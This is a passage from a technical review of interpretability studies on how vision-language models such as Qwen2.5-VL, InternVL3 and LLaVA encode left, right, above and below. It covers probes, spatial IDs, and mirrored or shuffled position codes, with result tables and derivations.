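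This mechanism seems to matter little in the intact Qwen and Gemma models, because exchanging only the squares' tokens did not reliably change their answers. It may be the main mechanism in Pixtral, because strip patching works there in the same layers where the language model builds its own order after the removal.

### Adding the probes' directions to photographs

In the experiment described earlier, steering along the probes' directions raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.82 on 440 questions from COCO-spatial, a set of questions about spatial relations in MS COCO photographs. Steering along random directions raised it to 0.65. A question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly with the two options in both orders, so guessing would give 0.25.

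Accuracy was 0.77 with a single strength for all the wrong answers instead of the best one for each, assuming that the answers that were already right stayed right. When Cui, Prakash and colleagues reran every question at one fixed strength, accuracy was 0.709, because the edit made 6.4 percent of the correct answers wrong. In the same check, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy rose only from 0.527 to 0.536, and 18.5 percent of its correct answers became wrong.

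Probes trained on left and right also corrected a third of the errors about above and below, almost as many as probes trained on that relation did. The researchers suggest that both axes share a component for "first" and "second".

It isn't obvious how the edit helps, though. The formula as published adds the same vector to every image token, so the difference between a token on the left and one on the right doesn't change. "Amplifying" the order is therefore a loose description. The gain over random directions shows that these directions affect spatial answers, but not that the model already had the right order in too weak a form.

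### Spatial IDs on object words

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces object locations from the image tokens into the words of the question. The researchers ran a model on a photograph and its mirror image, with the same question about left and right, and copied part of the activations from one run to the other. Copying the image-token activations changed the answer in the early layers but lost its effect in deeper layers, where copying the text activations became more effective. Copying only the activations for the words naming the two objects affected the answer in a narrow band of middle layers, which shows that those activations hold the objects' locations there.

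To extract these locations, the researchers made 86,400 synthetic images. Each shows two objects in different cells of a 4 by 4 grid, on a random natural background. If $\phi(o; i, j)$ is the activation of the word for object $o$ when the object is in cell $(i, j)$, and $m = 4$ is the size of the grid, the spatial ID for that object is

$$\Delta^{(o)}(i,j) = \phi(o; i,j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i',j'} \phi(o; i',j')$$

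Subtracting the average over all cells removes whatever the word's vector contains regardless of location, such as its meaning. Averaging over $N$ objects then gives a universal spatial ID:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Delta^{(o_n)}(i,j)$$

The 16 vectors formed an approximate grid in the middle layers when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction. The vector for "left" was closer to the left-hand IDs and the vector for "right" was closer to the right-hand ones. In some models, however, the horizontal and vertical directions were highly correlated. LLaVA-1.5-7B also confused height with depth, since IDs that made it favour "above" over "below" changed its answers about "front" and "behind" too.

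Kang and colleagues then steered 11 models on COCO-spatial by adding one spatial ID to an object word and subtracting the ID of the opposite side. This reversed about 64 percent of the answers in the median model. Noise vectors of the same length reversed 29.5 percent, a sign of how strong the edit is. They scaled the IDs to five times the length of the word's own activation. For each model, they reported results from the three layers where the IDs worked best and measured the noise in those same layers, which favours the IDs.

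The effect was clearest on the object words. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, IDs taken from object words reversed 81 percent of answers when added to object words and 48 percent when added to the words "left" and "right". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 46 and 26 percent.

Unedited runs are better evidence of what the models normally do. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, the IDs on the object words deviated towards the wrong side more often when the model answered incorrectly. The later layers seem to follow the location they receive, and many errors arise before it reaches them. Blurring the object instead of another part of the picture distinguished wrong answers from right ones in LLaVA but not in Llama, and Kang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA's encoder causes some of its errors.

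### Deriving spatial IDs from position codes

Kang and colleagues also offer an explanation for why so many models have spatial IDs. Suppose one attention head updates the state $r_o$ of an object word from the image tokens $x_p$:

$$r_o \leftarrow r_o + W_{\text{out}} \sum_p \alpha_{o \leftarrow p}\, W_V x_p$$

The derivation makes two assumptions. One is that each image token is a sum of content, position and a small error,

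$$x_p = s_p + P\psi(p) + \varepsilon_p,$$

where $\psi(p)$ is the position code and $P$ a fixed matrix. The other is that the word attends almost entirely to the patch $p^*$ that contains the object. The update is then approximately $W_{\text{out}}W_V\big(s_{p^*} + P\psi(p^*)\big)$. Subtracting the average over all locations removes the word's own state and the object's content, which are the same everywhere, and leaves

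$$\Delta(p^*) \approx W_{\text{out}} W_V P\,\big(\psi(p^*) - \bar{\psi}\big)$$

A spatial ID would thus be the centred position code after multiplication by a fixed matrix.

Kang and colleagues call both assumptions very weak and consider the first explicitly true, because VLMs add positional encodings. The first assumption holds at the input of LLaVA's encoder, but the derivation needs it to hold in the language model. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) measured how much location information the tokens still contain there. Their paper, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, studies how LLaVA and InternVL draw a box around an object, and its supplement reports probes trained to predict each LLaVA token's exact cell in the 24 by 24 grid. After the merger, the probes were accurate mainly at the four corners. Accuracy then rose inside the language model and peaked at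 layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version.

The language model therefore seems to rebuild much of the exact location, so $\psi$ can't simply be the encoder's position code. A coarse "left" or "right" may remain even where the probes fail, because they had to identify one cell out of 576. Encoders with 2D-RoPE start with no position vector, but the strips in Qwen2-VL show that attention can create something similar.

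Taken literally, the second assumption is too narrow, because most objects cover many patches. If the word attends evenly to all of them and the position code is roughly linear, the result is the object's average location, which would work just as well. The strip patching is a bigger problem, because the answer there depended on tokens outside the object, and a word that attended only to the object would get no information directly from those tokens.

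To check the whole derivation, Kang and colleagues used a linear map to predict the spatial IDs of three models from their position codes. They limited the map to rank 3, so it could use only three directions of the position code. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the spatial IDs that the map explains.

| Model | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.458 | 0.854 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 0.610 | 0.869 |
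| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.605 | 0.903 |

These values are for the data used to fit the map, not for new locations. The best fit, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is also the least convincing, because the researchers used a one-dimensional sequence of sines and cosines as the position code, while the model uses two-dimensional rotations in its encoder and three position ids in its language model. If a code the model doesn't have explains 90 percent of the variation, any code that changes smoothly across the image would probably do well. The fit shows that spatial IDs vary smoothly with location, but it can't identify their source.

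Kang and colleagues found analogous temporal IDs in the video models LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3, which represent the timing of frames in text and have no explicit code for time. They conclude that such IDs can arise in ways other than the one they derived.

### Relations without precise boundaries

A spatial ID gives an object's location, but a model might need more information, such as each object's boundaries, to compare two objects. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (August 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues tested this on 614 photographs from What'sUp, a benchmark of household objects in controlled positions. They asked a model to draw a box around each object and, separately, to choose the relation between them from four options. Then they replaced the image tokens covering one object with an average token from other images and asked again.

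The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B of removing the target, the object whose position the question asks about.

| Image tokens removed | Boxes for the target | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| The target's tokens (4.2% of the image) | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| The target's tokens and a ring around them (6.7%) | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| Random tokens (6.7%) | 83.3% | 94.5% |

The box score is the share of correct boxes, averaged over three overlap thresholds. Without the target's tokens, the model could rarely draw the box but still named the relation almost as well as before. This fits the finding of Schaumlöffel and colleagues that the tokens covering an object determine the extent of its box. Naming the relation evidently depends on something broader, since removing the ring lowered the relation score by another five points.

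Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that spatial reasoning needs a coarse layout but not precise localisation. The evidence comes mainly from Qwen2.5-VL. Relation accuracy also hardly changed in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it started at 24.8 percent, which is about chance with four options, so it had little room to fall.

Qwen2.5-VL could answer without the target's tokens in at least two ways. The encoder may already have spread information about the target to neighbouring tokens, as the strips suggest. The model could also infer the target's position from the other object. If a photograph contains two objects and the visible one is on the right, the missing one is probably on the left. Removing both objects at once would help to separate these explanations.

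However, when Liu, Li and colleagues left the object's tokens in place but prevented all later text from attending to them at any layer, Qwen2.5-VL's relation accuracy fell much more than when the tokens were blanked. Perhaps the language model can restore a blanked token's information from earlier tokens, whereas blocking attention stops the text from reading anything at that location. Whatever the reason, the tokens at the object's location take part in the normal computation.

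The two tasks also use largely different attention heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they shared only two of their ten most important heads. Disabling the heads for boxes still lowered relation accuracy considerably, so the tasks must share some earlier steps.

### Image tokens, object words and the last token

These studies found the mark in different places, partly because they looked in different places.

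| Study | Where it found the mark | What the tests varied | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assouel and colleagues | Image-token keys, caption words, last token | Place in a regular grid | Qwen2-VL-7B |
| Cui, Prakash and colleagues | Image tokens, including the background | Place in a row or column of three | Five |
| Kang and colleagues | Object words in the question | Cell in a 4 by 4 grid | Eleven |
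| Liu, Li and colleagues | Image tokens on and around the object | Left, right, in front, behind | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL |

Most of the results fit the same sequence. The encoder adds location information to the image tokens, and the words for the objects receive it in the middle layers. The last token then receives the location of the relevant object before retrieving the colour. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the location is clearest at the caption's words up to about layer 15 and at the last token around layer 19.

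The disagreement is about how an object's location reaches the words. In Kang and colleagues' derivation, it comes from the object's own patch, whereas strip patching and the removal of object tokens both suggest that it comes from a wider area. Both could be right if the language model first gathers location from the surroundings into the object's tokens, but neither group tested this.

It is also unclear whether a spatial ID is a coordinate or partly an ordinal index. Kang and colleagues' images contain two objects in different cells. When one object is in the leftmost column, 12 of the 15 remaining cells are further right, so the average for that column also contains "left of the other object". Extracting the IDs again from single-object images would remove this component, and any difference between the two sets of IDs would be the part that depends on order.

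## Which position code decides left and right

A model needs some signal about where the image patches lie to represent an object's position. Inside the vision encoder, that signal is the position code. Researchers have removed, shuffled and mirrored this code in trained models and recorded the effect on answers about left and right. The language model's position ids and the order of the image tokens are separate signals, and editing them changes few of these answers while the encoder's position code is intact.

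### Removing one axis at a time

*Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* describes two ways to disable one axis of the position code. Masking sets every patch's number on that axis to zero, and shuffling randomly reassigns the existing numbers among the patches. The test used What'sUp photographs with the answer options "left", "right", "on" and "under". The table shows the percentage of correct answers Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave for each relation. Guessing would give 25 percent.

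| Edit in the encoder | Left | Right | On | Under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 91.3% | 100.0% | 83.5% |
| Rows masked | 46.6% | 78.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| Columns masked | 1.0% | 1.0% | 35.9% | 54.4% |
| Rows shuffled | 13.6% | 52.4% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Columns shuffled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 38.8% |

Masking the columns wiped out the model's accuracy on "left" and "right" and lowered it by 64 points for "on", almost as much as masking the rows did. Masking the rows brought "on" and "under" down to near chance but mostly spared "left" and "right". The paper's description of the two axes as disentangled is therefore too strong for this model. On a second set of photographs, with "in front" and "behind" in place of "on" and "under", masking the rows cut accuracy on "left" from 100 to 51 percent.

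The separation is clearer in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose encoder uses learned embeddings. With shuffled columns, the model answered 49 percent of "left" and 48 percent of "right" questions correctly, but 92 percent of "on" and 84 percent of "under" questions. Shuffling the rows had a milder, opposite effect, with 84 percent correct for "left" and 86 percent for "right", but 76 percent for "on" and 71 percent for "under".

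A picture remains recognisable after either edit. Masking the columns lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at matching attributes to objects only from 90.8 to 89.1 percent.

According to Cui and colleagues, Liu and Chen found a double dissociation in *Where Vision Controls the Answer* (2026), which used computer-generated scenes. Removing the encoder's width code harmed one kind of judgment, and removing its height code harmed the other. This rules out the explanation that one task is simply more fragile, which a single drop in accuracy would not.

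Cui and colleagues removed the column code from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B and asked them two-option questions. Left–right accuracy fell to between 48.0 and 50.1 percent, while up–down accuracy changed by at most 5.6 points. The column code is therefore necessary for left–right answers in all three models.

### Giving each patch the opposite column

To test whether the column code is also enough to determine the answer, Cui and colleagues used the mirror edit described earlier, which gives column $c$ of an image $W$ patches wide the code of column $W - 1 - c$. Under 2D-RoPE, the offset between two patches then becomes

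$$(W - 1 - c_j) - (W - 1 - c_i) = -(c_j - c_i),$$

so every horizontal offset changes its sign and every vertical offset stays the same. In an encoder with learned embeddings, the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ receives the trained vector of the mirrored cell, $\tilde{x}_{r,c} = x_{r,c} + e_{r,\,W-1-c}$. Qwen3-VL uses both kinds of code, and the researchers mirrored both at once.

They point out that the architecture makes some effect likely, since the edit is nearly the same as moving every patch to the other side of the picture while leaving its contents unchanged. But the image tokens still enter the language model with their original order and ids. The encoder's output therefore conflicts with the token sequence, and only an experiment can show which one the answer follows.

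The main test used CV-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs. It has 383 questions on left and right and 267 on above and below, each with two options. The last two rows of the table cover only questions that the model answers correctly for both the original photograph and a flipped copy.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right accuracy without edits | 90.1% | 93.2% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
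| Unedited answer equals the answer for the flipped photograph | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% | 46.0% |
| Answer after the mirror edit equals the answer for the flipped photograph | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% | 87.5% |
| Left–right answers that the edit changes | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% | 83.3% |
| Up–down answers that the edit changes | 5.1% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Cui and colleagues base their main claim on the first three models, in which the edit reproduced the flipped-photograph answer on 84.3 to 93.2 percent of the questions. The low figures in the last row show that the edit doesn't scramble spatial answers in general.

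They also ran the experiment the other way round, by flipping the photograph and then reversing the column numbers so that each patch got its original number back. This mirrored the contents of the patches and the order in which they entered the language model, but not the position codes. The answer moved away from the one given for the flipped photograph alone on 84.1 percent of the left–right questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 91.4 percent in Qwen3-VL-4B and 76.0 percent in InternVL3-2B. Mirrored details, such as a mug handle or a face pointing the other way, evidently contribute little to these answers.

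### A preference for "left"

Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers "left" to 71.0 percent of the questions, far more often than is correct. This bias explains the 46.0 percent in the table and also inflates the 87.5 percent. Given the 71.0 and 46.0 percent figures, the model answers "left" to at most 75 percent of the flipped photographs, so an edit that simply made it always answer "left" could reach 75 percent agreement without mirroring anything.

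Splitting the changed answers by their original value shows how much of the effect is a fallback to "left".

| | "Left" answers that change | "Right" answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.8% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95.7% | 92.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62.2% | 100.0% |

The fallback clearly affects Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers, but it explains only part of the effect. It can't turn a "left" into a "right", and the edit did this to 62.2 percent of the original "left" answers. The gap remained when the researchers listed "right" first, so the model prefers the word "left" rather than the letter A.

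### Four options

On the questions the models answered correctly before and after a real flip, the mirror edit changed 99 to 100 percent of the left–right answers. The share of answers that moved to the opposite side was 94.9 percent in InternVL3-2B, 90.6 percent in Qwen3-VL-4B, 82.3 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 72.1 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. What'sUp offers four options, so a random change of answer would reach the opposite side only one time in three.

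In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the remaining 27.9 percent changed to "on" or "under", as did 17.7 percent in the 3B model. These changes are unrelated to reversing left and right, and they are why the 7B model's agreement with the flipped photograph is lower on What'sUp (71.4 percent) than on CV-Bench (93.2 percent).

Mirroring the rows changed 60.4 percent of left–right answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although it should have left them unchanged. Across all of that model's left–right questions, 118 answers changed, and 111 of those became "on" or "under". The model had mostly switched to a vertical relation rather than confusing left with right. In these four-option questions, editing one axis can therefore determine which axis the answer describes.

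### Shifted and shuffled columns

To find out how much of this effect is specific to the mirror, Cui and colleagues compared the mirror with the half-grid shift and the random permutations described earlier. On CV-Bench, the mirror changed 83.3 to 95.4 percent of the left–right answers, and the shift changed 77.6 to 84.0 percent. The mirror exceeded the stronger of the two controls by 15 to 16 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, but by only 3 to 5 points in InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which could be chance. On What'sUp, the mirror and the shift changed almost the same number of answers, and 67 to 97 percent of the shift's changes were to the opposite side. Although the shift isn't a neutral control, since it also reverses some pairs of objects, these results suggest that most of the effect isn't specific to mirroring.

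The random permutations reverse some pairs of objects and not others, so the two groups can be compared. The researchers could locate both objects from existing annotations for 57 to 63 percent of the CV-Bench questions in the comparison. The table shows how many answers changed on these questions. The third column is the second column plus the published difference.

| Model | Random columns, order of the objects kept | Random columns, order reversed | Mirror |
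|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2% | 62.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.6% | 44.6% | 93.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | 43.5% | 69.6% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.1% | 61.0% | 83.8% |

A model that followed only the order of the objects would have 0 percent in the second column and 100 in the third. One that the shuffling merely confused would have the same figure in both. The actual differences, 18.9 to 31.0 points, lie in between, and a simple mixture gives them a meaning. Suppose a share $f$ of the answers follows the objects' order in the shuffled code, and the rest change with probability $d$ whatever the order. Then

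$$P(\text{change} \mid \text{kept}) = (1-f)\,d, \qquad P(\text{change} \mid \text{reversed}) = f + (1-f)\,d,$$

and the difference between them is $f$. On this reading, a fifth to a third of the answers still follow the order when the columns are in disarray. The share could well be higher with an intact code, because shuffling tears apart the columns of a single object.

The results on What'sUp are less favourable. When random permutations changed an answer, the Qwen models switched to the opposite side only 3 to 39 percent of the time, mostly below the one in three expected by chance. InternVL3-2B did so 40 to 84 percent of the time. The Qwen models seem to need neighbouring columns to stay together before they give the opposite answer.

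It is also hard to tell whether a model's answer depends on the order of two objects or, more crudely, on which half of the picture the object in question is in. A permutation that puts a cup to the right of a plate usually puts the cup in the right half, too. The half-grid shift can help separate the two, because when both objects start in the same half, it moves them to the other half and keeps their order. InternVL3-2B changed 96.8 percent of its answers in these cases and 82.6 percent where the shift reversed the order, which is what we'd expect if its answers depend mainly on the half. In the other three models, the share of changed answers was 27 to 50 points higher when the shift reversed the order than when it kept it, so their answers depend more on order.

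The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the agreement of 84 to 93 percent suggests. The models need the column code, and rearranging it coherently is enough to move most left–right answers to the opposite side, even with four options. In the random permutations on CV-Bench, the direction of the change partly follows the two objects. The rest of the flip rate reflects some mix of disruption and attention to the half of the picture, which the published edits don't fully separate.

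### Boxes and printed words

Some of the best evidence for a mirrored layout comes from tasks without answer options. Cui and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-VL models photographs with similar objects on the left and right, and asked them to draw a box around the one matching a description that contained "left" or "right". After the mirror edit, the 7B model's box matched the one it draws for the flipped photograph in 57.3 percent of 131 cases, compared with 3.8 percent without the edit. A match requires the model to pick the other object and place the box at that object's mirrored location, which is unlikely to happen by accident if the edit merely disrupts the model. But about a third of the boxes fitted neither the original photograph nor the flipped one.

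They also showed the models images of 100 single printed words. With mirrored columns, the models didn't read a single word correctly, but 32 to 34 percent of their readings began with the first letters of the reversed word, compared with 3 to 4 percent for an unrelated control word. The letters kept their shape within each patch, so their order must have come from the position code. The models' failure to read any word correctly shows that the edit also damages fine detail.

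### The encoder's last layer

2D-RoPE rotates the queries and keys again in every layer, so an experimenter can mirror the columns in some layers but not others. In Qwen2.5-VL, only layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 use global attention. The table shows the share of left–right answers on CV-Bench that changed.

| Layers with mirrored columns | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 95.4% | 83.3% |
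| The 28 window layers | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| Layer 32 only | 72.5% | 86.6% |

In the 7B model, mirroring the four global layers changed exactly as many answers as mirroring all 32 layers. The first three global layers together accounted for only 18.7 percent. The window layers can be expected to have little effect, because the two objects in a question often lie in different windows. But the architecture doesn't explain why the last global layer matters so much more than the other three.

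In the 3B model, mirroring the last layer alone had the full effect and changed answers in both directions. Mirroring all the other layers also changed some answers, but across all left–right questions, 69 of these changes went from "right" to "left" and only one went the other way. Mirroring the earlier layers thus mainly triggered the model's preference for "left".

Cui and colleagues stress that this localization concerns the rotations that matter for the final answer, not where the encoder first represents a direction. Probes can already decode the order of three squares about a third of the way through the encoder of Qwen2-VL-7B. Information present that early can still have little influence on the answer if a later layer computes it again.

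Nobody has explained why the last layer dominates. An encoder may relate whole objects to each other only after assembling them from patches. Li and colleagues studied this assembly in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They cut off the encoder after a chosen layer, passed its output through the rest of the model and used a logit lens to find the word closest to each patch. Over 50 photographs, words for attributes such as "fur" and "yellow" became common from layer 5, peaked around layer 15 and then gave way to names of objects, such as "bear". When they used these words to decide whether a picture contained a given object, accuracy stayed near 50 percent until about layer 12.

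One weakness of the method is that the network connecting the encoder to the language model was never trained on early-layer outputs. Li and colleagues argue that it can process them anyway, since the final state is a sum of all layers' outputs. LLaVA's encoder also differs from Qwen2.5-VL's, so the order in which it processes information only hints at why direction might be determined late.

### Rotations and learned embeddings

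With 2D-RoPE, direction has to emerge from attention between patches. To analyse how this happens, Li and colleagues reduced the problem to two objects, A and B, each occupying a single patch. They used an encoder with only four channels, the minimum for two axes.

Invented numbers can illustrate the principle. Consider one pair of channels for the horizontal axis that turns 0.1 radians per column. Let A's query and B's key be a quarter turn apart, with lengths whose product is 2, and let A's score for itself be 0. If B is five columns to the left of A, A's score for B is $2\sin(0.5) \approx 0.96$. If B is five columns to the right, it is $-0.96$. The weight that A gives to B is then

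$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_{AB}}} \approx 0.72 \ \text{(B on the left)} \quad \text{or} \quad 0.28 \ \text{(B on the right)}.$$

A's vector takes in more of B's content in one case than in the other, and later stages can use this difference as information about direction. The mirror edit swaps the two weights. It has no effect on two patches in the same column, because their horizontal offset is zero with or without the edit.

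The same example shows why slow channels contribute little. A pair that turns 0.001 radians per column would give weights of 0.5025 and 0.4975, which a later layer could hardly distinguish. Li and colleagues see such indistinct positions as a weakness of encoders with 2D-RoPE. Their remedy, RoPE scaling, amplifies the positional signal in the low-frequency channels. In the example, making the slow pair turn ten times as fast would widen the gap between the weights about tenfold.

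They report that RoPE scaling improves spatial reasoning with or without fine-tuning, and that the models keep their general abilities. Cui and colleagues describe the gains more cautiously, as mostly higher accuracy on benchmarks. Such gains fit the view that a weak position signal limits these models. But the gains don't show which axis had the weak signal, or that a given answer followed the position code, because we can't predict which wrong answer a rescaled code would produce, though we can for a mirrored one. The association Li and colleagues report between the horizontal part of attention and left–right judgments is also correlational.

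The mirror edit works for both kinds of position code. It changed 95.5 percent of left–right answers on CV-Bench in InternVL3-8B, which pairs a larger language model with the same type of encoder as InternVL3-2B. The result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was nearly the same. By default, InternVL3 cuts a picture into several tiles, and mirroring the embeddings within each tile still changed 86.2 percent of the 2B model's answers.

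Mirroring the rows made InternVL3-2B, which uses learned embeddings, swap left and right on 33 of 196 What'sUp questions. This almost never happened in the Qwen2.5-VL models, but it also happened on only 1 of 155 questions in InternVL3-8B, which uses learned embeddings too. The size of the language model is therefore a more likely reason for mixing up the axes than the type of embedding, though one larger model isn't enough to settle this.

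The models more plausibly differ in what they compare. A learned embedding encodes absolute positions, which makes it easy to check whether an object is in the left half, while rotary offsets give the order of two objects more directly. The half-grid shift results fit this explanation, because InternVL3-2B was the only one of the four models that changed its answers regardless of order, and it is also the only one without rotations in its encoder. However, the four models differ in many other ways, and the test has not been repeated on InternVL3-8B.

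### Why errors remain

InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B still get more than a quarter of the left–right questions wrong, even though the encoder's position code can reverse most answers. Cui and colleagues asked each question again with the two objects swapped, which reversed the correct answer. In 64 to 93 percent of the errors on both axes, the model gave the same relation both times. It might have failed to connect the relation to the correct object, or it might have ignored the second object and answered from the first one's place in the picture. In either case, a better position code would not necessarily fix the errors.

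Results from SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, support the same conclusion. It answered 84.1 percent of the left–right and up–down questions correctly, and the original model answered 76.1 percent. SpatialLadder's language model combined with the original encoder reached 85.3 percent. Its encoder combined with the original language model reached only 72.0 percent, perhaps because the two parts no longer matched. The whole gain therefore came with the language model, at least in this one case.

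### Up and down

Mirroring the rows has a weaker effect on answers about above and below. On CV-Bench, it changed 51.4 percent of these answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 51.5 percent in Qwen3-VL-4B and 69.8 percent in InternVL3-2B. A model that had lost the vertical information and guessed between the two options would also change about half of its answers. Comparing mirroring with other rearrangements of the rows helps to rule this out. Mirroring changed more answers than the strongest of the other rearrangements, by 20 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 27 in InternVL3-2B. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the margin was 10 points and could be due to chance.

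On What'sUp, the row mirror changed 78 to 84 percent of the "on" and "under" answers, 33 to 58 percentage points more than the other rearrangements did. This is good evidence that the models use the row code for these answers. The direction of the changes is less informative than for left and right, because random rearrangements of the rows also swapped "on" and "under" in most of the answers they changed.

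One reason for the weaker results may be that answers about vertical relations depend less on the image. Cui and colleagues cite *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), which compared 14 VLMs' answers to real and blank images. Every capable model took horizontal relations from the image but relied largely on prior expectations for vertical ones, except for "on" and "under" in simple tabletop scenes. A lamp is usually above a table, so a model can often answer correctly without using the image.

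The contents of the photographs also matter. When Cui and colleagues turned the What'sUp photographs upside down, 28 to 50 percent of the "on" and "under" answers stayed the same, compared with at most 4 percent of answers when the photographs were flipped left to right. But a cup resting on a chair arguably still rests on it in an inverted photograph, so the model's unchanged answer need not be a mistake. The comparison mixes the difference between up–down and left–right with the difference between physical support and mere arrangement, so it doesn't show that the vertical axis alone explains the result.

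The researchers also flipped the photographs vertically and gave the patches their original row numbers back, so the contents were flipped but the position codes were not. Restoring the row numbers changed the models' answers to the flipped photographs on 36 to 65 percent of the "on" and "under" questions, compared with 92 to 98 percent for the horizontal version. A stricter count includes only answers that returned to the original one, on questions where the model had correctly changed its answer after the ordinary flip. By that count, the vertical effect is clearly smaller than the horizontal one only in InternVL3-2B (66 versus 91 percent).

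The row code also affects judgments of depth, because things higher up in a photograph tend to be farther away. Mirroring the rows changed 43.9 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about which object is closer, compared with 19.7 percent for mirroring the columns. But other rearrangements of the rows pushed the answers in the same direction, and the pattern of changes did not recur on a second benchmark. The height cue seems to depend on an intact row code, but there's no good evidence that mirroring the code reverses the cue.

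### What carries over to counting

These tests concern relations between two objects, while the total number of objects doesn't depend on where they are. Counting accuracy probably dropped after the mirror edits because of the same kind of damage that made printed words unreadable, so the drop is not evidence for or against a running count.

The left–right results show that image tokens already carry location information when they enter the language model, and that the model's answers follow this information even when it contradicts the order of the tokens. A counting mechanism could therefore use locations from the encoder to distinguish objects or track which ones it has counted. Whether it does is still unknown, since a mechanism that adds one at each object could rely on the causal mask instead of location.

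Mirroring the position codes only in the encoder's last layer would make a better test. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this edit still changes 72.5 percent of the left–right answers, and because the first 31 layers process the picture normally, it may do less damage to how the objects are represented. If the model's totals stayed correct, a researcher could read the latent count at each object and check whether the counts follow the mirrored positions. The picture would need several objects in one row, so that a left–right mirror reverses their order.

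## Whether the language model uses the order of image tokens

In the models tested so far, editing the encoder's position code reverses most left–right answers even though the image tokens stay in their usual order. The language model might therefore treat the tokens as a bag, a collection whose order carries no information. This would do little harm to its answers about two objects, but it would prevent the model from keeping a running count along the sequence.

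### Shuffled tokens in LLaVA-1.5

A simple way to test whether the language model uses token order is to shuffle the image tokens between the encoder and the language model. Cui and colleagues discuss an experiment of this kind on LLaVA-1.5. Shuffling barely changed the model's accuracy on CV-Bench but sharply lowered it on a synthetic benchmark without semantic shortcuts. A semantic shortcut is general knowledge that lets a model answer without using the image. For example, a model can guess that a keyboard is below a monitor without locating either.

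The small loss on CV-Bench is weak evidence that the language model treats image tokens as an unordered bag. Shortcuts are one reason. Another is that the tokens are shuffled after they pass through the encoder, so each keeps any traces of its original location. A rough trace may be enough to tell left from right in a photograph. The probes of Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's language model then rebuilds more exact locations, perhaps using position ids or token order. Shuffling would prevent this, which could explain why it lowers performance so much more on a benchmark where position is the only cue.

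The shuffle also can't separate the effects of position ids and token order, because LLaVA-1.5 numbers its tokens consecutively and a token that moves gets a new id.

### The argument from vector length

The researchers who shuffled LLaVA's tokens blame the length of the image vectors, which they found to be roughly 10 to 100 times that of text vectors. Long image vectors, they argue, produce long keys, which would make a word's attention scores for image tokens enormous. Training compensates by pushing these scores down, so words end up giving image tokens little weight. If $p_v$ is the weight a word gives to image token $v$, $s_v$ the score and $\phi$ the angle that the rotary encoding adds, then

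$$\frac{\partial p_v}{\partial \phi} = p_v\left(\frac{\partial s_v}{\partial \phi} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial \phi}\right).$$

A small $p_v$ makes the whole expression small, so position has little effect on the weight.

The argument has a gap at the start. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, and a key that is $M$ times as long multiplies the score differences between positions by $M$ along with everything else. A long vector can drown a position vector that is added to it, but not a rotation. LLaVA's language model also normalises each token before it computes queries and keys. Leaving out the trained scale and a tiny constant, this step is

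$$\text{RMSNorm}(M\mathbf{x}) = \frac{M\mathbf{x}}{\text{RMS}(M\mathbf{x})} = \frac{\mathbf{x}}{\text{RMS}(\mathbf{x})} = \text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x}).$$

An image token whose vector is 50 times as long therefore has exactly the same key in the first layer, so training does not have to reduce very large attention scores.

The derivative is correct, but it says less about position than it seems to. For two image tokens $a$ and $b$, the ratio of the weights is

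$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{s_a - s_b},$$

which doesn't depend on how much attention goes to text. If a word gives only a tenth of its attention to the image, position can still decide how that tenth is divided among the patches. A low total weight reduces everything the word receives from the image, colour as much as location.

Length can matter in the residual stream, however, because each layer adds its output to the token's existing vector. Suppose an image token's state is $M\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1, and attention adds a perpendicular vector $\mathbf{a}$ that also has length 1. The token's direction then turns by

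$$\arctan\left(\frac{1}{M}\right),$$

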